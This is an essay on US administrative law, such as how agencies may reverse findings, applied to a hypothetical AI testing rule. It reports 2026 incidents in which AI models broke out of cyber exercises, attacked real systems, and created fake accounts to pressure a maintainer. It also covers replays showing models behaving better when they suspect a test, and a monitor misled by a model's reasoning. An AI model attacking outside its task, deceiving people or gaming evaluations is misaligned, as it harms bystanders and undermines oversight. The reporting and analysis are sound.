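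The other case concerned the Tongass National Forest in Alaska. In January 2001 the Agriculture Department banned most new roads in undeveloped parts of the national forests. It included the Tongass because it found that the existing plan for that forest would leave those areas at risk. In 2003, under a new president, the department exempted the Tongass, this time finding that the plan protected those areas well enough. In Organized Village of Kake v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Ninth Circuit rejected the exemption by six votes to five. The majority accepted that the department could have given more weight to local jobs on the same record, but held that it could not contradict its earlier finding without explaining what had been wrong with that finding.

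### Refusing to regulate in the first place

A skeptical agency has more freedom if no rule exists yet. Anyone may petition it to write one, and it must answer within a reasonable time, but courts rarely overturn a refusal. They assume that an agency knows best how to spend its limited staff and money.

The most famous exception is Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), which concerned EPA's duty under the Clean Air Act to regulate vehicle emissions that may endanger health or welfare. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) recounts how 19 environmental groups petitioned the agency in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. EPA refused in 2003, after receiving nearly 50,000 comments. It thought the gases were not "air pollutants" under the Act and added that, even if they were, it preferred research and voluntary programs to piecemeal rules.

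The Supreme Court ruled against EPA 5–4, even though it called its review of such refusals "extremely limited". Justice Stevens held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants and that EPA's reasons for doing nothing had to come from the statute. A preference for voluntary programs had no bearing on whether the gases endanger anyone. EPA could decline to regulate if it found no danger. Some remaining scientific uncertainty was not enough to justify declining, unless it was so profound that EPA could not make a reasoned judgment and EPA said so.

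This ruling makes it harder than skeptics might expect for an agency to justify inaction by saying the science is unsettled. An AI office would have to explain why the disagreement between experts such as LeCun and Bengio prevents any reasoned judgment about the particular danger in the statute, not just point out that they disagree. That would be difficult if the office's own biologists had already measured how much a model helps an amateur.

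The concerned experts could rely on Massachusetts only if Congress had written a similar command. If an AI statute said that the office "may" issue rules it considers useful, the office could decline by citing other priorities, and a court would probably accept that. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, requires the Under Secretary to issue three sets of rules, so doubts about the science could affect how strict the rules are but could not justify issuing none.

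### Five scientists at the Energy Department

The fullest recent example of an agency changing sides is EPA's repeal of its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger people. The D.C. Circuit had upheld that finding in 2012. In early 2025 the Energy Department recruited five outside experts who had criticized mainstream assessments of climate change: the physical scientists John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin and Roy Spencer, and the economist Ross McKitrick. According to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (EELP), the department wanted "a critical assessment of the conventional narrative on climate change".

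The Climate Working Group, as the five were called, accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that many climate models predict too much warming and that most kinds of extreme weather show no long-term trend in the United States. They also thought that American emission cuts would affect the global climate too little to detect. The Energy Secretary released their report in July 2025, the same day EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin announced the proposed repeal (Holland & Knight, 2025).

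In the proposal, EPA mainly argued that the Clean Air Act did not let it regulate emissions in response to global climate change. As an alternative, EPA proposed a new scientific finding that the record did not support the 2009 conclusions, and it relied on the working group's report for that finding.

More than 85 other scientists, led by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, quickly published a review of over 400 pages that accused the five of cherry-picking studies and misreading others. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which have advised the government on science since the Civil War, wrote a separate report for the docket. They concluded that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger.

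Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued in Massachusetts on 12 August 2025. They argued that the working group was an advisory committee and had ignored the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The department dissolved the group in early September. On 17 September the judge ruled that the Act applied but declined to issue an emergency order. According to Harvard EELP's timeline, the case ended on 30 January 2026 with a judgment that the department had broken the Act's rules on open meetings, public records, fair balance and improper influence.

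An agency is entitled to ask critics to test a consensus, and the five had respectable credentials. Francis Menton, a lawyer and blogger who supports the repeal, describes them as among the top people in their field. But the department chose only critics, had them work in private, and gave other scientists no chance to respond before EPA relied on the result.

### What EPA relied on in the end

EPA received about 572,000 comments, and the largest share concerned the science. On 12 February 2026 President Trump announced the final repeal and called climate change "a giant scam". But by then EPA had removed the attacks on climate science from the rule (Chemnick 2026, *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal*).

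In a footnote to the final rule, EPA wrote that it was not relying on the working group's draft or final report "for any aspect of this final action", partly because of commenters' concerns. It did not adopt the alternative scientific finding. It summarized the comments on climate science but declined to answer them because they were no longer relevant to its reasons. It set aside the National Academies' report for the same reason. EPA added that Zeldin "continues to harbor concerns" about the science, but that the agency could not resolve them under a statute that gave it no authority over the subject.

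EPA gave three main reasons for the repeal and wrote that each was enough by itself:

- "Air pollution" in this part of the Act means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. EPA also argued that it should never have made its finding separately from the standards that followed.
- Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide issues of great economic and political importance, and EPA found none here.
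- Vehicle standards are futile, because they would barely affect the climate.

The first two reasons are legal, and their strength doesn't depend on whether climate scientists agree. The third depends on science, but mostly on science that the working group's critics accept. EPA ran two models, one that the National Academies had endorsed and one that researchers had built in response to an Academies recommendation. It estimated that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicle exhausts would make the world 0.037 degrees Celsius cooler in 2100 than otherwise, and sea level 1.4 centimeters lower. The temperature difference was about 3 percent of the warming it projected after 2027. Actual standards would achieve perhaps half as much, and EPA considered either amount too small to matter.

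The estimates are scientific, but the conclusion that the estimated effects are too small to matter is mostly a judgment about policy and law. EPA pointed out that global temperature had varied by 0.14 degrees between 2016 and 2025, almost four times the effect it had calculated. The comparison is weak because a permanent increase in the average adds heat every year, whether or not anyone can distinguish it from annual variation. Also, 3 percent of a very large harm can still be large.

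The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA’s Endangerment Finding Repeal* argues that EPA has only moved its attack on the science under a "statutory" heading. The argument has some merit. EPA wrote, for instance, that greenhouse gas levels had risen since 2009 "without producing the degree of adverse impacts" expected then, a factual claim that many commenters had disputed. But EPA disclaimed any new scientific finding in a footnote to the same sentence, and its legal arguments do not depend on the claim. On the whole, EPA did not side with the skeptical scientists in the final rule, because it repealed the finding without deciding whether they were right.

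Dessler thought EPA had probably dropped the report because the agency could not defend it, according to e-mc2.gr's *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*. His explanation is plausible because, under *Fox*, EPA would have had to explain in detail what was wrong with the old scientific finding if it made a new one. It would also have had to answer the National Academies point by point.

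By taking the legal route, EPA gave up a chance at deference. Since Loper Bright, judges owe it none on what "air pollution" means, but they might have deferred to a well-explained judgment about the evidence. If EPA wins on this point, though, the victory will last much longer than a scientific finding, which a later administration could have replaced with a better one. Harvard EELP notes that such a ruling would prevent future administrations from regulating greenhouse gases under the Act at all.

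### The lawsuits over the repeal

Health groups and 18 young people challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit on 18 February 2026, the day EPA published it. An association that promotes electric vehicles followed two days later, and 24 states and about a dozen cities and counties joined in March.

The challengers' main procedural complaint concerns the futility estimates, for which EPA ran new models after the comment period had closed. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026) quotes their 29 July motion, in which they said that EPA first based its futility argument on the working group's draft and then substituted an analysis built on "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs". They asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that EPA could redo the work.

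EPA can reasonably reply that it had asked for comments on futility, that several commenters sent in modeling, and that its own results were similar to theirs. An agency may generally add data that answer a comment. But EPA presents futility as a ground that could by itself support repealing the standards, which makes the new analysis look critical rather than supplementary. The analysis also contains the kind of mistake that commenters tend to catch. For standards that cut vehicle emissions in half, EPA puts the effect on sea level by 2050 at 0.005 centimeters in its summary and 0.05 centimeters in the detailed section.

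The court has moved slowly. In April it postponed the main briefs until it had dealt with preliminary motions, according to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026). Menton wrote in July that it was too early to be sure, but he thought the court would probably move slowly, perhaps long enough for a Democratic administration to take office in 2029 and reverse course again. In mid-August, Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) reported that the court had still not decided the motions or scheduled the briefs. Both pieces come from outlets that favor the repeal. Briefing and argument in a case this size usually take many months, so the merits were almost certainly still undecided in December 2026. The repeal took effect in April, while the case was pending.

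### From Bengio to LeCun

An AI rule could be reversed in the same way. Suppose the Commerce office issues its testing rule in 2027, citing Bengio's work and the test in which a model doubled the number of volunteers who could grow a bacterium. In 2029 a new administration proposes to repeal the rule, citing LeCun. If the statute permits a repeal, the outcome in court would depend heavily on how the office explained its change of position.

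The office could accept the volunteer test but decide that the rule costs too much for the protection it gives. This would be a change of policy on the same facts, as in the lead-dust case, and the office would probably win in court if it answered the main comments about costs and benefits.

If the agency instead wrote that models give amateurs no real help, and cited LeCun's view that developers can train models not to help them, it would contradict a finding by its predecessor. It would then need more than an interview with LeCun, because it would have to explain what was wrong with the volunteer test.

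The office could also run the test again. Suppose that with a 2029 model and better safeguards, only 16 of 100 volunteers succeed, compared with 15 of 100 who have only the internet. A difference of one volunteer could easily be chance, so the office would have a good factual reason to drop the rule. The concerned experts would ask whether the volunteers had tried to get around the safeguards, and whether other models on the market were as well protected. If the office had decent answers, a court should let the repeal stand, because an agency should be able to meet its duty to explain with new evidence.

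Following EPA's approach, the new office could also argue that a "foreseeable" risk does not include a disaster that has never happened, so the statute never authorized the rule. It would then have little need to discuss the volunteers or answer Bengio, but it would have to persuade a judge who did not have to defer to its reading of the statute. Or it could call the rule futile because attackers can download foreign models that nobody tests. This might be the hardest argument for the concerned experts to answer, because the office could make it while accepting everything they say about the danger. They would have to show how much protection the rule gives despite those models. They could also point out that preventing 3 percent of a $1 trillion loss would save $30 billion.

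### What the first record can and cannot do

The office that writes the first rule can make some of these routes harder. It should state its factual findings one at a time, with the numbers, because Fox requires the fuller explanation only when a new finding contradicts an old one. A successor could agree with a vague finding such as "AI poses unprecedented dangers" and still repeal the rule, but would find it much harder to ignore "Thirty of 100 volunteers succeeded with the model, and 15 without it."

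The office could also say in advance which results would lead it to change its position. A successor would then have an honest reason for repeal if it got those results, and would have to explain itself if it repealed without them. The office could also publish the test materials, as far as safety allows, and have a national laboratory repeat the test. A new administration might stop CAISI from publishing, but it could not easily withdraw results that outside scientists already had. Those scientists could attach the old record to their comments, and the office would have to address it.

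Policy judgments are easier to reverse than factual findings, so an office that wants its rule to last has another reason to misrepresent its policy judgments as science. But a developer could challenge that misrepresentation in the first lawsuit. An office that labels its policy choices honestly has to accept that the next administration may choose differently.

People's reliance on a rule gives it some extra protection. In Department of Homeland Security v. Regents (2020), the Supreme Court rejected the first Trump administration's attempt to end a program for immigrants who had arrived as children, partly because the department had not considered how people had relied on it. Hospitals or insurers that depended on AI test results could make a similar argument, but they could only insist that the office consider their interests, not that it keep the rule. EPA argued in 2026 that reliance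 cannot save a rule the agency had no power to issue.

The record is even less useful against officials who leave the rule in place but don't enforce it. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. If the new office stopped investigating developers that skipped their tests, the concerned experts would have little basis for a lawsuit.

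Congress can also cancel a recent rule without discussing the evidence. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, it needs only a simple majority in each house and the president's signature, and the agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it. Rules from the last months of an administration are the most exposed, because the next Congress gets another chance to vote on them. An office that spent three years perfecting its record could lose the rule this way, so it has a reason to issue a narrower one sooner.

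### Elections and evidence

People who welcome such reversals can make a serious democratic argument for them. In State Farm, Justice William Rehnquist wrote in a partial dissent that a change of administration is a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reappraise the costs and benefits of its rules. Voters don't elect the staff of CAISI, and an election is one of the few ways they can influence how much risk the country accepts from AI. If they choose a president who promised faster development and fewer rules, it would be odd if the previous president's appointees could keep control of the policy by leaving behind a large enough record in support of it.

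EPA made the same argument for its repeal. It wrote that climate policy had been a major issue in the 2024 election, and it called the change of administration "an independent and sufficient basis" for revising its legal interpretations. This goes too far, because EPA also argued, citing Loper Bright, that a statute has one best meaning, fixed when Congress passed it. If so, an election is a fair reason to reexamine the statute, but it can't change the statute's meaning.

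The majority in the Tongass case accepted that "elections have policy consequences" but held that an agency still may not discard its earlier factual findings without a reasoned explanation. Voters can decide that cheaper and better models are worth a small chance of an epidemic, but their decision doesn't change how many volunteers grew the bacterium.

The difficult assumptions lie between these two, such as whether the volunteers' success would carry over to a real attacker. The office's appointments will affect what it assumes. A new administration seems entitled to adopt a less cautious assumption, provided that qualified biologists hold that view and the office openly acknowledges the change. If two of the office's three biologists had supported the old assumption, the dissenting third could have a good deal of influence after an election.

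## A worked response to AI-risk skeptics

Suppose Congress has passed a law like the July text of the FRONTIER Act, and concerned experts are the first to run the Commerce office. Their rule, the comments on it, the office's answers and CAISI's opinions are hypothetical, but the evidence that both sides cite is real.

The rule would apply to large frontier developers. Before releasing a new model, or putting it to work inside the company, a developer would have to:

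- test whether the model can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help (the cyber test);
- test whether it stays within the limits of a task when breaking them would help it succeed (the loss-of-control test);
- run both tests in an environment that an outside engineer has checked for leaks (the containment standard);
- document the safeguards that will contain any danger the tests reveal.

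The rule sets no pass mark and requires no license. Most of it has a clear basis in the July text from the US House of Representatives, which would require each large developer to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assess every model against them. The containment standard has a weaker basis, because the bill mentions cybersecurity only as protection for a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The office would point out that the bill's list of requirements is a minimum, and that its definition of catastrophic risk covers developing a model as well as releasing it.

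The office makes this finding:

> In 2026, several frontier models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In later simulations, some continued to attack despite clear evidence that the target was a real person. Attacks that spread through shared software have already caused more than $1 billion in damage. The office therefore finds a foreseeable and material risk that a more capable model, acting without meaningful human oversight, will contribute to damage on that scale.

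A commenter can check the first two sentences. The second refers to NotPetya, which spread from a hijacked update to Ukrainian accounting software. The third combines a forecast with a policy judgment.

### What the models did

The office's main evidence comes from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve hidden data from a practice network. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models left such exercises and broke into real systems. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts and a fourth among transcripts this search had missed. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic adds to its released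 models.

Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It published a malicious package in a public software repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model then got into a security company's database. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security firms that scan new packages, and the repository removed the package within an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In its reasoning, it identified the company as real but assumed the exercise included it. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated systems after its own target shut down, and stopped when it recognized a company's name. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

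The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, had its own incident in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. In nine of 43 runs, it adds, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organizations. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. The technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts by several models. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into approving it, conduct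 that Anthropic called "a severe form of dishonesty". The attempt failed, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's first account, in July, was more favorable to its models. It described the company's three known incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had described the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation after concluding that the reasoning was biased toward calling the internet simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real. An office that relied on the July account, or a skeptic who attached it to a comment, would be citing an explanation that Anthropic has withdrawn.

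### What the replays found

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 had simply misread its surroundings. It showed each piece of evidence from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which classified 79 percent of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, only 1 percent of the steps in the model's written reasoning clearly identified evidence as real.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with changes. When it added stronger signs of a real internet just before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which the model's reasoning allowed that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Telling the model outright that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan, although in 22 percent of those runs the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.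 A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. The research model was easier to stop. When Anthropic gave it permission to quit if its environment broke, it quit in every replay that began when its target went down.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the British incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). On a long task, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator invented every response, and separately asked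 it about the situation.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. These counts include runs in which the model only prepared an attack. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave bad reasons, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was fake. In 12 percent of its answers, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the world was fake, although Anthropic had deployed it in June 2026.

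In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
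| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the reason for the drop, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic found that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, and thinks this may explain some of the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the newer models were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test, a possibility that appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2 percent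 of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave differently in real use.

OpenAI's models went in the opposite direction, from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported that increase in September. But in 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it might be more careful on the real internet.

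### The comment about badly secured tests

LeCun blames the incidents on poorly isolated test environments and, as Constantin reports, thinks many AI labs don't understand basic cybersecurity. A well-prepared comment would quote the testers to argue against the office. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. According to The Record, UK AISI conceded that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations" had partly enabled the other incident.

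A weak answer:

> The office has considered the comments about test security. Its experts have reviewed the recent incidents and conclude that they show a serious and growing risk.

This response never mentions isolation, so a judge could not tell whether anyone at the office had thought about it. The Federal Communications Commission's answer on radio waves and memory has the same fault.

A strong answer:

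> The commenter argues that badly secured test environments caused the 2026 incidents. The office agrees that better isolation would have prevented them, but poor isolation does not explain why, in replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 continued after its notes described the target as a real person. The commenter can fairly reply that the replays were simulations and that newer Anthropic models attacked much less. CAISI's staff still disagree, because OpenAI's newer models attacked more and because customers connect such models to the internet on purpose. Only the loss-of-control test depends on this point. If poor security was the whole cause, that is a reason for the containment standard.

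The office loses very little by making this concession, because it can then cite the skeptic in support of part of the rule. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) takes the same view of containment, that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

The office could also cite an incident that did not involve a failed test environment. After a software maintainer rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind (Anthropic, 2026). The harm was far from catastrophic, and the owner's instructions may have contributed to the agent's behavior, so the case is better as a supporting example than as the basis for a finding.

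### The comment about what models can do

The second skeptic writes that current models cannot do what the office fears and will not be able to soon. There is evidence for this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations, so some scores may exaggerate what models can do. When Mythos 5 held back in the 100 simulated exercises, it did so mostly because of practical obstacles, which suggests that its limited ability was protecting people.

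The office also has evidence. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, completed both of UK AISI's simulated networks. It completed one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. UK AISI also found, in a narrow set of tests, that the length of the cyber tasks models can finish alone had been doubling every few months. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, which counts against the argument that models lose track of a plan after a few hours.

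A weak answer:

> AI is advancing rapidly, and skeptics have repeatedly underestimated it. Models may soon acquire the abilities in question.

The first sentence is true but is about skeptics in general. The second would fit almost any rule about almost any technology.

A strong answer:

> The commenter argues that no current model could carry out an attack that does $1 billion in damage. The office knows of no model that has done so. The worst attempts of 2026 did limited damage, and cheating may have inflated some test scores. But a model completed both of UK AISI's simulated networks in May, and models worked for 10 to 34 hours in the Anthropic incidents. The commenter expects progress to stall. CAISI's staff expect further gains because the length of tasks that models can finish has been doubling every few months. The cyber test is useful in either case, since a developer whose model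 lacks the ability will report that and need no extra safeguards for it.

The last two sentences are the most persuasive, but they aren't enough on their own. Testing for an impossible danger would still cost money, so the office also has to show that the danger is plausible enough to test for. The evidence from May is good enough for that, though it might not be good enough to justify a rule that kept models off the market.

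### The comment about extinction forecasts

The third skeptic sends a 30-page comment on why nobody can estimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The office may not have to answer this comment, since its finding is not about extinction. It should answer anyway, because reporters and judges will have heard of the dispute.

A weak answer:

> Leading AI researchers, including two Turing Award winners, put the risk of extinction at 10 percent or more. Even a much smaller risk would justify this rule's modest cost.

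This answer is worse than saying nothing, because it makes the forecasts part of the office's reasoning. The developer can now challenge every one of them in court, along with the choice of researchers and the arithmetic.

A strong answer:

> The commenter argues that forecasts of human extinction have no sound basis. The office agrees that nobody can check them against past cases. In a 2026 survey, experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high for rapid AI progress as for slow progress. Some of CAISI's staff find such figures useful for planning research because they show which assumptions matter, but other staff don't find them useful. The office would issue the same rule even if every extinction forecast were worthless, because the statute covers far smaller disasters.

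The last sentence has to be true. If the office's economists had counted a tiny reduction in extinction risk as a benefit, the rule would depend on the forecasts after all.

Without those benefits, the office needs another way to justify the cost. Agencies that can't estimate a benefit sometimes work out how large it would have to be. Suppose the rule costs developers $200 million a year and an attack on the scale of NotPetya costs $10 billion:

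$200 million / $10 billion = 0.02

The rule then pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by two percentage points. A skeptic can dispute whether testing would lower it that much, but the dispute would be about cyberattacks, which have happened, and the office would not need to estimate the chance that AI ends the world.

### When one reason fails

All three strong answers rest on the claim that some part of the rule would survive even if the skeptic is right. Courts accept such arguments within limits. In BDPCS v. FCC (2003), a dispute over a company's defaulted bids for radio licenses, the D.C. Circuit explained that when an agency gives several independent reasons, the court will uphold the decision if any one of them is valid, unless the agency would not have acted on that reason alone.

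A similar test applies when a court strikes down one provision and must decide what happens to the rest. In MD/DC/DE Broadcasters Association v. FCC (2001), the Federal Communications Commission had given broadcasters two ways to show that they recruited fairly. The D.C. Circuit found one unconstitutional and canceled both, because it doubted that the Commission would have adopted the other by itself.

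The office should therefore list the evidence each provision needs. The containment standard needs only the undisputed fact that models got out of exercises and did damage. The cyber test needs evidence that models are approaching dangerous ability. It also has a second basis, because the bill covers help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people who tried to use Claude for cyber operations between December 2025 and August 2026. People directed those operations, so they are weak evidence of whether a model would act alone, but a test of a model's skill is relevant both to misuse and to a model acting alone. The documentation duty needs the least evidence, since the bill itself would require developers to explain how they reduce risk. The loss-of-control test depends most on the replays.

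The office should also state that it would have adopted each provision without the others, and check that each would work in practice on its own. After Ohio v. EPA, it can't rely alone on a clause asserting that the rest of the rule survives if a court strikes down part of it. The office can explain that an isolated environment makes any dangerous test safer, and that a developer can measure a model's hacking skill without measuring whether it obeys limits. But the containment standard would cover little if a court struck down both tests, so the office should also apply it to the developer's own cyber tests.

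### How a developer's lawyer would attack

A good lawyer would not raise extinction, because the office has already dropped that argument, and would start with the gap between the harm in the incidents and the harm in the statute. The British incident caused no known harm, and the worst of Anthropic's incidents went no further than one company's database. The bill's threshold is $1 billion in property damage. To bridge that gap, the office cites NotPetya, which people carried out without a frontier model. The office can reply that "foreseeable" would mean little if someone had to lose $1 billion first. That is probably right, but the judge will decide that question, and none of the replays measured how much damage a model could do. The office can only reduce this weakness by adding evidence from people who study how attacks spread.

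The lawyer's next point would be that the 2026 tests removed the protections that customers get. According to Anthropic, the cyber classifiers on its released Fable 5 model, which screen for dangerous requests, would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. The strong answer on test security omits this and should include it. The office could partly reply that one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it would have accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. But the company's live monitors reliably caught the behavior, so a fair-minded judge might conclude that this failure never put the public in much danger.

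The lawyer can also make a subtler argument, that the office treats the simulation results inconsistently. It distrusts good results from newer Anthropic models because the models may have noticed the test. Yet it counts GPT-6 Astra's bad results, although that model nearly always recognized the simulation in its reasoning. Discounting only the reassuring numbers makes the office look as if it had decided in advance. Järviniemi and colleagues argue for taking bad results seriously because models in the real incidents also stated, wrongly, that their targets were simulated. OpenAI has reported similar statements in 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't establish how much to discount a figure of 32 percent. The office should drop its sentence about OpenAI's newer models or add the 89 percent figure beside it.

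The lawyer would also ask who did the measuring. Anthropic investigated its own models. In the British study, an Anthropic model, Opus 5, ran the simulator and graded the results, including its own, and only a small number of researchers could read the unredacted transcripts. None of this means the results are wrong, and Anthropic's findings were mostly embarrassing to the company. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript from its own incident, and METR, an independent evaluation group, is investigating. But an office that relied on the British replays without repeating them would have trouble defending details it had never seen. CAISI could run the 100 exercises with a different grader and publish the results, which would also make the work the agency's own.

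The hardest attack to answer is that the rule may not work. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment this severe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that an earlier model's most concerning behavior appeared only during monitored internal use, and argues that pre-deployment testing cannot be the main means of control. The lawyer would ask why a government-required test would find a problem that a capable developer missed, especially when newer models are better at recognizing tests.

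The office can answer that Anthropic had never run an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution, and that it has since added one. A required test could spread that lesson to developers that have not had an incident. The office can also explain why it doesn't rely on developers to volunteer for testing. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company released that model without the institute's testing, the first time it had done so. These answers support requiring some test, but they do not show that a good score means a model is safe, and the office should admit this in the rule.

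The containment standard and the documentation duty seem likely to survive on the evidence, although the containment standard has a weaker basis in the statute. The cyber test also has a good chance of surviving. The loss-of-control test is the most vulnerable to challenge, because its supporting evidence comes from simulations that some models recognized and from models without their usual safeguards. The office could strengthen the test before the final rule by requiring developers to run it both with and without those safeguards and to report how often the model's reasoning mentioned a test. If the attacks disappeared whenever the safeguards were on, the skeptics would have a good argument for dropping the test at the next yearly review.
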